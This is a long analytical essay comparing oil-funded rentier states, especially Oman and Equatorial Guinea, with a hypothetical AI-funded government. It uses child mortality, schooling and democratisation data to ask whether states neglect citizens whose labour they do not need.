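# Rentier states as evidence on how regimes treat citizens whose labour they do not need

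## What a rentier state is and why it is compared with an AI-empowered regime

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from rents, usually paid by foreigners, and little from taxing its own people. The best-known examples are oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the other Gulf monarchies, along with Libya, Equatorial Guinea and Venezuela. Political scientists have studied such states since the 1970s, mostly to find out why so few of them became democracies and why their economies so often disappointed. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently become interested in them because a government that lives off oil hardly needs its citizens to work, and a government that lived off AI systems might not either. The oil states are the nearest existing evidence on how such a government would treat its people. Some of them give their citizens free health care and a job for life,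 while others leave most of their citizens in poverty.

### Rent, and the states that live on it

In economics, rent is the income that the owner of a scarce asset, such as an oil field, receives beyond the cost of production. Suppose a barrel of oil costs $10 to extract, including a normal profit for the driller, and sells for $70. The other $60 is rent for the field's owner. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, the Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi (1987) quotes Adam Smith's point that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from them. So an oil owner's rent depends on geology and the world market, and very little on whether the people living above the oil are skilled, healthy or content.

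Early in the twentieth century, economists used the term "rentier state" for European countries that lent money abroad, as Ross (2001) notes in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*. The modern meaning comes from the economist Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 study of Iran, which applied the term to countries that regularly received substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. Oil was the main source, but fees for pipelines and for ships passing through the Suez Canal also counted. Mahdavy held that Iran became a rentier state in roughly 1950–56, after which the structure and sources of its economic growth were different.

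Beblawi and the political economist Giacomo Luciani made this into a theory of the Arab oil states in a volume they edited in 1987. In his chapter, Beblawi sets four conditions for a rentier state. Rents must predominate in the economy, which is a matter of judgment because every economy has some. They must come from abroad. Only a few people can take part in generating them, while everyone else distributes or spends the money. And the government must be the main recipient.

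The rents must come from abroad because domestic rents are paid out of wealth that other people in the country produce, whereas foreign money can keep an economy going with hardly any domestic production. Even more important, a rentier state's revenue must depend on the work of only a few people. A country that lives off tourism sells its beaches and climate, which are gifts of nature just as oil is, but Beblawi doesn't count it as a rentier state if most of its people help earn the money. Ross likewise excludes farm exporters, because crops seldom yield rents, the proceeds mostly go to private sellers rather than the state, and growing them takes a lot of labour.

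By that test, the Arab oil states of the 1980s were about the purest real cases. Beblawi put oil at more than 90 per cent of their budget revenue and at least 95 per cent of their exports. No more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force produced and distributed it.

The resource curse is the claim that resource wealth makes government, growth or living standards worse than they would otherwise be. People often confuse it with the idea of a rentier state, which describes only where a government's money comes from. The claim may be false for a given country or even in general. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, traces the term's first published use to Richard Auty in 1993, and counts hundreds of studies that report some version of the curse and a handful that call it an illusion.

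### What taxes give a government reason to do

When a government gets all its money from taxes on its citizens' earnings, building a school raises its future revenue, because the pupils grow up to earn more and pay more tax. Clinics, which keep people alive and at work, also raise revenue, as do roads and honest courts. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in their essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025), call this a return on investment. They include free speech and social safety nets too, arguing that people who have them are more likely to take risks and come up with something new.

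Collecting the tax gives the government a reason to consult people as well as school them. Taxpayers can hide their income, delay payment or revolt, so a ruler who wants a lot of money from them does better with their consent. Historians of early modern England and France trace the demand for representation to monarchs' attempts to raise taxes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states have also needed people for the army and the civil service, and that the need for motivated soldiers and educated workers has given states reason to pay for mass schooling and extend political rights. These incentives also rest on the possibility that a population will overthrow a government that treats it badly enough.

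When oil replaces most taxes, a government gains little revenue from making its citizens more productive. On Beblawi's figures, everything other than oil brought in less than a tenth of the budget. If the citizens of such a state became 10 per cent more productive, and their tax payments rose in step, the government's revenue would rise by less than 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a government funded entirely by those taxes. The school may still be worth building, but it is no longer a way to fund the state. Luciani concluded that a rentier state can do without an economic policy: "all it needs is an expenditure policy", a line Gray quotes in *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*.

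A rentier state also does not need taxpayers' consent. Beblawi argues that citizens who pay virtually no taxes are far less demanding about political participation. Ross calls this the taxation effect and pairs it with a spending effect, in which the government uses oil money for patronage that weakens demands for democracy.

The taxation effect is less well supported than its popularity suggests. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence, in any period, that taxation in the region had led people to demand that their rulers account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes set off revolts, especially in the countryside, but no push for democracy. If Waterbury is right, oil only made a bargain between these populations and their rulers less likely to develop, rather than taking away one they already had.

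A government with oil income still depends on people in some ways. It needs them to staff the ministries and the police, and soldiers who come from the population may refuse to fire on it. Gray thinks classical rentier theory was too simple in treating the state as free to do as it liked once it had handed out enough money. On Gray's account, even rich Gulf governments need a base level of legitimacy, and since about 1990 they have had to respond to unemployment, population growth and Islamist opposition, though without giving up any real power.

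### The comparison with AI

The comparison worries the people who make it mainly because AI might remove the need for soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers.

Drago and Laine expect AI that can do most human jobs to resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine. It takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and those who control it can earn money without relying on many people. Governments would then depend on taxes from the companies that make or use AI. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine compare this with oil's share of revenue, which is about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia and about 30 per cent in Norway. They list Norway as a rentier state, although at 30 per cent it doesn't meet the usual definition. They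 use the term "intelligence curse" for the loss of incentive to invest in people once AI replaces their labour, and they write that it is taking hold when the accounts of ordinary governments start to look like those of the resource states.

The Intelligence Curse disputes the common claim that some jobs, such as teaching, are safe because people will always want a human to do them. It grants that parents will want human teachers, but argues that the government will have lost its reason to fund the school. Drago and Laine are also sceptical of a universal basic income, because a state that taxed its AI companies to pay for one could fall behind states that didn't.

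Drago and Laine expect AI revenue to do more damage than oil revenue. Even a complacent oil state has some reason to prepare its people for when the oil runs out, but AI won't run out and keeps improving. An oil state also still needs people to manage its income and defend it, whereas AI and robots could take over the bureaucracy and the army along with the rest of the economy. They conclude that autocracies with labour-replacing AI will succumb to the curse, and that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping it.

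Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with influence more than income. They argue that states serve human interests tolerably well only because they depend on people at every level. States depend on citizens for tax, and the paper cites rentier states as existing examples of governments that need their citizens less and answer to them less. States also depend on people to staff the security forces. This limits how much harm a government can safely do to the people its soldiers come from, and an individual soldier or police officer can refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks, and might let a government predict unrest and shut it down before it built up any pressure. Automation would also weaken the check that human officials provide by applying the law with some discretion.

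An AI-empowered regime here means a government whose revenue, administration and armed force come mainly from AI systems rather than people. No such government exists yet. Both works describe how one could arise, but they differ on how people would live under it. Drago and Laine expect deprivation by default, with people unable to earn a living and dependent at best on charity. Kulveit and colleagues think that could happen, but they also describe a milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", in which crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, while citizens have less and less say over anything important.

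People can lose their influence over a government and still be cared for by it, so a forecaster has to treat loss of influence and loss of care separately. The standard example is the oil states that Beblawi wrote about, whose citizens had little say in government but received a great deal of money from it.

### Two opposite predictions

Rentier state theory predicts that a ruler with oil money will be generous, buying the population's acquiescence with welfare, jobs and subsidies. Political scientists call this mass co-optation. Beblawi writes that it began in Kuwait in the early 1950s, when Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim started buying land from notable families at prices that had little to do with its market value, to give them a stake in the new state. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates copied the system within a decade or two. By the 1980s the Gulf governments were providing schooling, health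 care and much else free or nearly free. Citizens who had no business or private job could expect a government job, and most who wanted one got it, though Beblawi says that civil servants usually saw their main duty as being available in the office during working hours.

Formal models, which describe mathematically how a ruler would spend the state's money to stay in power and grow rich, predict the reverse. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) find two reasons in this literature for a ruler to neglect citizens. Schools and clinics bring little financial return when the state's revenue comes from oil, and spending on schools can also threaten the ruler's power, because educated citizens with some resources of their own are better placed to challenge it. The models therefore predict kleptocracy, in which a small elite keeps the state's income for itself.

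Both camps start from a ruler who doesn't need the citizens' taxes, but they disagree about what that ruler will do with the rents. Each has real examples. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar rents per head, but Oman's government built up public services very quickly, while in Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the wealth. The two patterns can also occur together. In Beblawi's generous Gulf states, a prince who ran a ministry could take a share of its spending without surprising anyone.

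So the loss of the financial motive, which is central to Drago and Laine's argument, doesn't by itself determine how a government treats its people. Something else must explain the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, and rentier state theory is of limited help in identifying it. Eibl and Hertog point out that the theory's proponents almost took generosity for granted and never explained in detail why it would be in the ruler's interest. Drago and Laine quote this puzzle and treat neglect as the default. Eibl and Hertog also expect a narrow kleptocracy, all else being equal. But all else hasn't been equal across the oil states, so forecasting how an AI-empowered regime would behave requires knowing what leads governments to depart from that default, and how often they do.

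We first compare the cases side by side, to see how widely the treatment of citizens varies and whether it depends much on the government's need for them. We then use the average effect of oil money on government as a base rate. Next, we test possible explanations for the variation: what a ruler gains by paying people who bring in no revenue, threats from below, institutions older than the oil, the line between citizens and everyone else, and what happens when oil revenue falls. Finally, we consider which findings would still hold if AI replaced oil, and put numbers on a forecast.

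## Comparing the cases: need for citizens and treatment of them

Testing whether governments that need their citizens less also treat them worse requires measuring need and treatment separately. Otherwise the argument is circular, because anyone can explain generous welfare by assuming that the government must have needed its people. None of the usual measures is very good on its own.

### How little a state needs its citizens

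The most common measure is the share of government revenue that comes from rents. Based on Drago and Laine's figures for oil's share of revenue, a 1 per cent rise in citizens' output would raise revenue by about 0.25 per cent in Saudi Arabia and 0.7 per cent in Norway.

Rent's share of government revenue moves with the oil price. A government that collects $75 billion in oil rent and $25 billion in tax has a rent share of 75 per cent. If the rent halves, the share drops to 60 per cent, even though taxpayers pay the same amount. The share also depends on what counts as rent. Gulf governments own some of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, which invest oil income abroad. The economist Daoud, in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*, counts the returns as rent too, using much the same test as Beblawi. A budget that lists these returns as non-oil income makes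 the state look less dependent on rent than it is.

Looking at taxes directly avoids some of this. Daoud cites International Monetary Fund calculations that put taxes in the Gulf at less than 5 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. In advanced economies the figure is about 25 per cent. Gulf governments collect even less than this 5 per cent from their citizens, since foreign residents and companies pay part of it.

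Rents per citizen measure how much a government can spend on its citizens more than how much it needs them. Two governments may both get three-quarters of their revenue from oil, yet one may have $1,000 a year for each citizen and the other $50,000. Published figures are usually per resident, which makes them much lower than rents per citizen in the Gulf. If half the residents are foreigners with no claim on the welfare system, rents of $20,000 per resident are $40,000 per citizen.

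The foreign share of the workforce is a guide to whether the economy could run without citizens. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where roughly nine workers in ten are foreigners, the economy largely does. This measure doesn't show how much the state relies on citizens in the ministries and the police, where they hold most of the posts that matter to a ruler. A large public payroll doesn't prove that the state needs its citizens' labour, however. Iraq's government employs about 40 per cent of the country's workers and pays them twice what private employers do, and Daoud regards this as a way of distributing oil money rather than payment for productive work.

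Reliance on citizen soldiers matters because soldiers can refuse orders, but conscription is a poor measure of that reliance. Norway conscripts its citizens, but Qatar, the UAE and Kuwait also introduced or revived conscription for male citizens in the 2010s. A government may do this to build loyalty as much as to fill the ranks. The size of the army also does not show who protects the ruler. Kuwait's army could not stop the Iraqi invasion of 1990, and a US-led coalition restored the ruling family. In Equatorial Guinea, Moroccan soldiers guarded President Teodoro Obiang for years after he took power.

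### How a state treats them

Under-five mortality is the number of children, out of every 1,000 born alive, who would die before their fifth birthday at current death rates. It is the best single measure of material treatment in poor countries, because the wealth of a small elite hardly affects it. If the richest 5 per cent of families lost no children, the national rate would fall by only about a twentieth, but the same families could easily earn enough to double the country's average income.

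Child mortality is a much less useful measure once the rate is low. In *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality*, the United Nations' latest estimates, Sharrow, Hug and colleagues (2026) put both Qatar and Sri Lanka at 5.9 for 2024, though Qatar is many times richer. The measure also misses most migrant workers, who usually leave their children at home. And foreign donors pay for vaccines and mosquito nets in many poor countries, so a falling rate needn't mean that the government has started to care.

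Eibl and Hertog get round the donor problem partly by looking at secondary schooling, which they consider a harder test than primary schooling because it takes more public money and donors have supported it only patchily. But enrolment figures don't show whether pupils learn anything or what the schooling is for. Some research finds that mass schooling can teach people political compliance, so a ruler might build schools for reasons that have little to do with pupils' welfare.

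National averages can also hide people whom the government leaves out. To account for them, Eibl and Hertog use expert ratings from the Varieties of Democracy project. These run from 0, in countries where at least three-quarters of people lack decent basic health care or schooling, to 4, where fewer than 5 per cent do. The ratings depend on the experts' judgment.

Physical safety from the state means freedom from killing, torture, disappearance and arbitrary imprisonment by the government. Researchers usually measure it by coding human rights reports, which are least detailed for the most closed countries. The reports also don't capture fear, since a government that nobody dares to oppose may have few opponents to arrest.

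Political rights cover whether people can organise, publish and vote the government out. Measures of these rights can miss informal influence, such as a ruler's habit of consulting leading families. They also do not show whether the population is fed.

### Eight oil states side by side

The mortality figures in the table below are deaths per 1,000 live births, with 90 per cent uncertainty intervals in brackets, and come from Sharrow and colleagues. The entries on dependence are rough classifications based on where the money comes from and who does the work. The two oil shares come from Drago and Laine.

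| Country | Dependence on citizens' work and taxes | Under-five mortality, 1990 | 2000 | 2024 | Citizens' say over the national government in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Very low: gas and oil income, overwhelmingly foreign workforce | 20.8 | 12.5 | 5.9 (5.4–6.4) | Hereditary emir; a referendum ended elections to the advisory council |
| Kuwait | Very low: oil income, mostly foreign workforce | 17.2 | 12.7 | 8.1 (7.6–8.6) | Hereditary emir, who suspended the elected parliament in May |
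| UAE | Very low: oil and business income, overwhelmingly foreign workforce | 15.1 | 10.7 | 4.8 (4.1–5.6) | Hereditary rulers; selected voters choose half of an advisory council |
| Saudi Arabia | Low: about 75% of revenue from oil, large foreign workforce | 44.1 | 21.9 | 6.0 (4.1–8.9) | Absolute monarchy; no national elections |
| Oman | Low: oil and gas income, large foreign workforce | 39.4 | 16.5 | 10.3 (9.3–11.4) | Hereditary sultan; elected council with little power |
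| Equatorial Guinea | Low: oil and gas income from fields that foreign companies run | 176.7 | 154.5 | 68.0 (35.0–128.1) | President who took power in a 1979 coup; no real competition |
| Venezuela | Hard to classify: oil income, much reduced since the early 2010s | 29.6 | 21.5 | 24.2 (15.1–38.8) | Authorities declared the president re-elected without publishing full results |
| Norway | High: about 30% of revenue from oil; taxes and employs its citizens | 8.7 | 4.9 | 2.5 (2.3–2.8) | Competitive elections |

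Among the six states with low or very low dependence on their citizens, the highest child mortality rate is about fourteen times the lowest. Mortality doesn't consistently fall as dependence rises. Oman probably depends on its citizens more than Qatar does, yet its child mortality rate is higher. Eight well-known countries aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common each outcome is, but they do rule out any simple rule that a government neglects people it doesn't need.

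The gap between welfare and liberty is clearest in the Gulf. The World Health Organization fact sheet *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026) gives a world average of 37.4 deaths per 1,000 live births, and all five monarchies are far below it. Qatar and the UAE have lower rates than the United States, where the rate is 6.5. Yet citizens can't vote any of these governments out, and good welfare doesn't guarantee physical safety from the state either. Saudi Arabia executed more than 300 people in 2024. Dictatorships without much oil can also have low child mortality. Belarus has an estimated rate of 2.3, slightly below Norway's.

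Venezuela's estimated rate was higher in 2024 than in 2000, but the interval is too wide to be sure that the true rate rose. Much of what went wrong there came after its oil income collapsed, so its current poverty is weak evidence of what a government with plenty of rent chooses to do.

Norway has the best figures in the table and is the least like a regime that doesn't need its people. Most of the government's non-oil revenue comes from taxing residents and businesses. If Norwegians stopped working, the government would lose most of its income, along with its hospitals, its civil service and its army. Norway also had strong democratic institutions before it had oil. Its case shows that a state with a large oil income can be governed well while it still depends on its citizens. It doesn't show whether good government would last if that dependence ended, because Norway has never been in that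 position.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea compared

Money explains some of the spread in the table, since Qatar has much more rent per citizen than Equatorial Guinea. Oman is a more useful comparison for Equatorial Guinea because Eibl and Hertog put natural resource rents in both countries slightly above $8,000 per head in 1995–2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had one autocrat for decades. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman from 1970 until he died in 2020, and Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979.

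Eibl and Hertog report that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Infant mortality counts deaths before the first birthday and child mortality counts deaths before the fifth, so child mortality is always at least as high.

Eibl and Hertog appear to have swapped the labels "infant mortality" and "child mortality". *Infant Mortality Rate for Oman*, a World Bank series republished in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, gives rates of 156.9 in 1971 and 9.5 in 2010, close to the figures they call child mortality. For Equatorial Guinea in 2010, UNICEF's country profile *Equatorial Guinea* gives an under-five mortality rate of 109.4, while FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for Equatorial Guinea* gives an infant rate of 75.1. The published comparison therefore sets infant deaths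 in Oman against deaths of all children under five in Equatorial Guinea.

Most of the figures in the comparison can be put on a comparable basis. IndexMundi's *Oman*, which copies an older round of UN estimates, puts under-five mortality at 216.4 for 1971, and UNICEF's *Oman* puts it at 11.7 for 2010. The 263 for Equatorial Guinea in 1971 is harder to check, because the older UN series in IndexMundi's *Equatorial Guinea* starts only in 1982, at 200.4. If 263 is about right, Oman's rate in 1971 was less than a fifth below Equatorial Guinea's, whereas the published figures suggest it was 40 per cent below.

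The correction also narrows the final gap, making Equatorial Guinea's under-five mortality rate in 2010 about nine times Oman's rather than twelve. But the contrast that Eibl and Hertog wanted to explain is real, because Oman's rate still fell by about 95 per cent, from a higher starting point than the published figures imply.

By 2024 the best estimates of under-five mortality were 10.3 deaths per 1,000 live births in Oman and 68.0 in Equatorial Guinea, more than six times as high. The Equatorial Guinean estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of 35.0 to 128.1, but even the low end is more than three times Oman's rate. UNICEF estimates that 3,727 children under five died in Equatorial Guinea in 2024. At Oman's rate, fewer than 600 would have died.

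The comparison uses rents per resident, which probably understates how much Oman's government had to spend on each citizen, because the country has had a large foreign population for decades. If a third of its residents were foreigners over the period, its $8,000 per resident would have been $12,000 per citizen.

Timing is a bigger problem, because Oman began exporting oil in 1967, whereas Equatorial Guinea's first big field began producing only in 1996. By the time the period of similar rents began, Oman's government had been spending oil money for almost thirty years. One way to allow for this is to compare equal periods from each country's starting date. In the 28 years after 1967, Oman's under-five mortality fell from roughly 268 to 24, about 91 per cent. In the 28 years after 1996, Equatorial Guinea's fell from 168 to 68, about 60 per cent. Equatorial Guinea made slower progress even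 though better vaccines and treatments were available in the later period.

Estimates of Oman's early infant mortality can't be precise, because the country had so few health services. They show mortality already falling by almost 4 per cent a year in the 1960s, under a sultan who built hardly any clinics. But the decline then accelerated, to about 6 per cent a year in the 1970s and almost 10 per cent in the 1980s. Eibl and Hertog attribute the new sultan's generosity to a revolutionary movement that threatened his throne.

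Climate might also explain part of the difference, because malaria kills many young children in tropical Africa and Oman is mostly desert. The nearby islands of São Tomé and Príncipe are also tropical, and they are poorer than Equatorial Guinea and have never produced oil. Sharrow and colleagues estimate that under-five mortality there fell from 108.7 in 1990 to 13.6 in 2024. The upper end of the 2024 interval, 25.5, is below the lower end of Equatorial Guinea's, so malaria cannot explain the whole difference.

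### How Equatorial Guinea's rulers used the oil

Equatorial Guinea consists of several islands and a mainland territory between Cameroon and Gabon, and became independent from Spain in 1968. Its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, soon made himself president for life. His government killed thousands of people, a large part of the population fled, and the cocoa plantations that had supported the colonial economy fell into ruin. In August 1979 Obiang, his nephew and a senior officer, overthrew him and had him executed.

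The country had a violent family dictatorship and hardly any public services long before it had much oil, so oil can't have created the neglect. Oil gave the ruling family an enormous income, and the family didn't have to change anything to get it.

The American company Mobil found the Zafiro oil field off Equatorial Guinea's island of Bioko in 1995 and began production the next year. Foreign companies supplied the equipment and most of the skilled workers, so the country came about as close as a real economy can to raising revenue without its citizens' labour. For a decade it had one of the fastest-growing economies in the world.

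A US Senate subcommittee's 2004 investigation of Riggs Bank in Washington revealed how the family controlled the money. The government, its officials and the president's relatives held more than 60 accounts at the bank, with balances that at one point approached $700 million. Oil companies paid into one of the government's accounts, and withdrawals from it needed the signatures of Obiang and either a son or a nephew, both of whom held government posts. The investigators traced about $35 million from that account to two companies whose owners the bank could not or would not identify.

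Another son, Teodoro Nguema Obiang, was minister of agriculture and forestry, with an official salary of less than $100,000 a year. He bought a $30 million mansion in Malibu, a private jet and a collection of sports cars, and his property in Paris included a mansion on one of the city's most expensive avenues. In 2014 he settled a US corruption case by agreeing to give up assets worth about $30 million. A French court convicted him in 2017 of laundering embezzled public money, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2021, by which time his father had made him vice-president.

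The government spent a good deal of the oil income inside the country, mostly on construction, including roads, government buildings and a new capital city in the rainforest. Health and education together received only a few per cent of the budget in the boom years. Building projects suit a kleptocracy because officials can own shares in the firms that win the contracts, whereas nurses' salaries are paid in small sums and offer little to steal. Eibl and Hertog describe the resulting state as still embryonic outside the security services.

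Conditions in Equatorial Guinea have improved, but slowly for a country that had so much money. According to UNICEF, 78 per cent of infants there receive the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and 53 per cent of children receive a second dose against measles. Both figures are 99 per cent in Oman. In Equatorial Guinea, 6 per cent of people still drink from rivers, ponds and other surface water, and about 65 per cent have at least basic drinking water, compared with 93 per cent in Oman. Only 54 per cent of young children in Equatorial Guinea have had their births registered, compared with practically all in Oman.

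Equatorial Guinea and Oman differ less on some other indicators. Stunting, in which a child is too short for its age because of poor nutrition or repeated illness, affects 17 per cent of young children in Equatorial Guinea and 13 per cent in Oman. In both countries, parents seek care for a little over half of children with symptoms of a chest infection. The surveys behind these figures may be years apart, so small differences mean little.

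Schooling in Oman and Equatorial Guinea can hardly be compared. UNICEF's *Children in Oman* describes primary and secondary education there as near-universal, and UNICEF puts literacy among Omanis aged 15 to 24 at 99 per cent. Its profile of Equatorial Guinea has no figures for attendance at any level, primary school completion or youth literacy. Equatorial Guinea's government could afford to collect these figures, so their absence suggests that it has little interest in how its schools are doing.

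Perhaps the most damning comparison is with countries that never had oil money. Equatorial Guinea's under-five mortality fell by about 62 per cent between 1990 and 2024, almost the same as the 60 per cent that Sharrow and colleagues report for the whole world. Malawi and Ethiopia, both far poorer, started with higher rates than Equatorial Guinea and now have lower ones, at 48.8 and 44.5 deaths per 1,000 live births. The intervals overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Still, one would expect an oil boom to have reduced child mortality more clearly than this.

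Very little has changed politically. Obiang won about 95 per cent of the vote in the official count of the 2022 election, and his government has jailed and tortured opponents throughout his rule.

### Why controlling for GDP misleads

Many statistical studies find that resource wealth is bad for health and education. Eibl and Hertog list such results for health spending, school enrolment, child mortality and the spread of HIV. They also point out a flaw in most of these studies, citing the political scientists Michael Herb (2005) and Jack Paine (2016). The studies control for GDP per head, so they compare oil states with other countries of the same average income, even though oil itself raised the oil states' GDP.

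Controlling for GDP can make oil appear to raise child mortality when it has lowered it. In an invented example, a country has a GDP of $2,000 per head and an under-five mortality rate of 100 per 1,000 births. It discovers oil, its GDP per head rises to $20,000, and mortality falls to 40, so oil has saved 60 children out of every 1,000 born. A researcher who controls for GDP will compare this country with one that reached $20,000 through manufacturing and has a rate of 10, and will conclude that oil causes 30 extra deaths per 1,000 births.

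The algebra is short. Let *Y* be income from everything except oil, let *R* be oil income, and suppose that mortality *M* follows

*M* = *a* − *bY* − *cR*

where *b* and *c* are the number of deaths that an extra $1,000 of each kind of income prevents. GDP is *G* = *Y* + *R*. Replacing *Y* with *G* − *R* gives

*M* = *a* − *bG* + (*b* − *c*)*R*

With GDP held constant, the estimated effect of oil is therefore *b* − *c*. If $1,000 of ordinary income prevents three child deaths and $1,000 of oil income prevents one, the estimate is +2, and oil appears to increase child deaths even though it reduces them. Holding GDP constant while adding a dollar of oil income means taking away a dollar of other income, which isn't what happens when a country strikes oil.

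The ideal comparison would be with the same country without oil, which nobody can observe. A few studies come closer by controlling only for conditions that existed before the oil. Eibl and Hertog cite two of them, Cotet and Tsui (2013) and Pineda and Rodríguez (2010), which find that resources improve human development on average. Outcomes in individual countries can still differ as much as those in Oman and Equatorial Guinea.

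The comparison at equal GDP still has some use, because the difference *b* − *c* roughly measures how much less good a dollar does when it arrives as oil rent. A forecaster may well care about that, because people under an AI-empowered regime could be better off than their parents and still receive very little of what the regime could afford to give them. Even for this purpose, the measure is biased against oil states. Part of their GDP is profit that foreign oil companies take home. And in countries without oil, good health and schooling are partly a cause of high income, so ordinary income looks more beneficial than it is.

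### Why "rentier" does not mean "poor"

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make a cruder mistake in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, partly to keep governments from losing interest in their citizens. As a precedent, they name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that rely mainly on oil income, and they write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty". They attribute this to the governments' lack of any incentive to look after their people.

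The description is at least arguable for Venezuela since its collapse, but it is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their under-five mortality rates, 6.0 and 10.3 deaths per 1,000 live births respectively, are too low for populations living mostly in abject poverty, and Oman could not have achieved nearly universal secondary schooling if its government had no reason to provide it. Some Saudi citizens are poor, and the government publishes little about them, but they aren't most of the population.

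The case for taxing AI doesn't depend on this sentence, and Irwin and colleagues could have named Equatorial Guinea instead. The error matters much more for a forecast, because the two countries named are among the clearest examples of a government looking after people whose taxes it doesn't need, and the sentence cites them as evidence that governments never do.

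## Estimating what oil money does to government on average

Researchers estimate what usually happens when a government gets oil money by comparing a hundred or more countries over several decades. A forecaster could use these averages as base rates, or starting estimates, and adjust them for whatever is unusual about a particular regime. Some of the averages are much less reliable than one would expect from the number of studies, mainly because oil money doesn't reach governments at random.

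### How bad government can cause oil dependence

Early studies usually measured a country's oil as a share of its economy. Suppose two countries each export $5 billion of oil a year. One has an economy of $100 billion, so its oil share is 5 per cent. In the other, decades of misrule have driven out most other business and left an economy of $10 billion, so its share is 50 per cent. A study that compares them will find that oil dependence goes with bad government, but this is reverse causation, since both countries export the same amount of oil and the bad government came first. Civil wars can mislead such studies in the same way, because they close farms and factories while offshore rigs keep pumping.

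Oil income per head is a better measure. Andersen and Ross (2014) prefer it in *The Big Oil Change* because the share makes poor countries look richer in oil than they are. But it is still biased, because rich democracies invest more than other countries in extracting their oil. Good government can therefore also raise oil output, which makes oil look better for democracy than it is.

Oil discoveries come closer to an experiment, since the size of a field depends on geology rather than on the system of government. Researchers can follow a country after a big discovery and compare it with similar countries that found little or nothing. But companies choose where to drill, and they may avoid countries at war. Jumps in the world oil price are also useful, because small producers hardly influence them. When the price roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, the governments of Gabon and Oman received a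 great deal of extra money. This method works less well for Saudi Arabia, which can move the price by changing its own output.

### Whether oil prevents democracy

Ross published the first careful worldwide test in 2001, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. The study used each country's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, to predict its score on a 0–10 democracy scale five years later. It controlled for income, religion, the country's earlier score and whether it was a rich Western country. A rise in fuel exports of one standard deviation, about 14 per cent of GDP, went with a score 0.49 points lower. For a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, the difference was about 1.5 points. As rentier theory predicts, exports of other minerals had a similar association with autocracy, but exports of food and other crops did not.

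Ross proposed three mechanisms. The rentier effect combines the taxation and spending effects with a group-formation effect, in which the state's money prevents independent groups, such as a self-supporting business class, from forming. In the repression effect, oil money lets governments spend more on their security forces. In the modernisation effect, oil growth creates few of the industrial and service jobs that elsewhere gave workers the skills and independence to press for democracy.

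To test a mechanism, Ross added a measure of it to the model and checked how far the estimated effect of oil shrank. Holding taxes constant shrank the effect by 17 per cent, whereas it should have removed the effect if oil worked entirely through low taxes. Government consumption accounted for 7 per cent and military spending for 6 per cent, while evidence that oil changes the mix of jobs was weak. Adding these figures together probably counts some of the effect twice, and still leaves more than two-thirds of the association unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years.

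A more serious weakness, which Ross reports in a footnote, is that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when the model compared each country only with itself over time. This method, called fixed effects, removes the influence of anything permanent about a country, such as its colonial history. The 0.49 points may therefore partly reflect other lasting differences between countries with and without oil. But almost every other factor in the model lost its significance too, so the 27 years of data may have contained too little change within each country to detect an effect.

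In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested whether resource income weakens democracy, using data from 1800 to 2006. They looked first at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy tended to be weaker when resource income was higher in eight of them and stronger in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. In a fixed-effects model covering 163 countries, oil income had a small positive estimated effect on democracy. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

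Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and found that most of those two centuries contain almost no information about oil's effects. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per head, in 2007 dollars, before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept much of the rent until the 1970s, so a theory about what rent does to governments can hardly apply before then. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

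The table gives Andersen and Ross's figures for the yearly chance of a transition to democracy.

| Period | Oil income above $100 per head | All other countries | Oil income above $500 per head | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.74% | 1.67% | 1.90% | 1.66% |
| 1981–2002 | 1.56% | 3.70% | 0.74% | 3.51% |

If the later rates held for twenty years, about 53 per cent of the autocracies with little or no oil would become democratic, against 27 per cent of oil producers and 14 per cent of major producers. The comparison also shows a mistake in Haber and Menaldo's study of the 53 countries. Many of those countries became more democratic after they grew rich in oil, but this doesn't show that oil did no harm, because countries without oil democratised faster.

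The table is weaker evidence that oil prevents democratisation than it appears. The rate of democratisation among all oil producers hardly changed after 1980, but it more than doubled elsewhere as dictatorships fell across Latin America, eastern Europe and Africa. Oil money may have protected rulers from being overthrown in this period, or autocracies in the Middle East may have survived for other reasons, such as American support for the Gulf monarchies. The figure for major producers also rests on very few transitions. If about twenty autocracies were above the $500 threshold at any time, 0.74 per cent a year amounts to about three transitions in 22 years.

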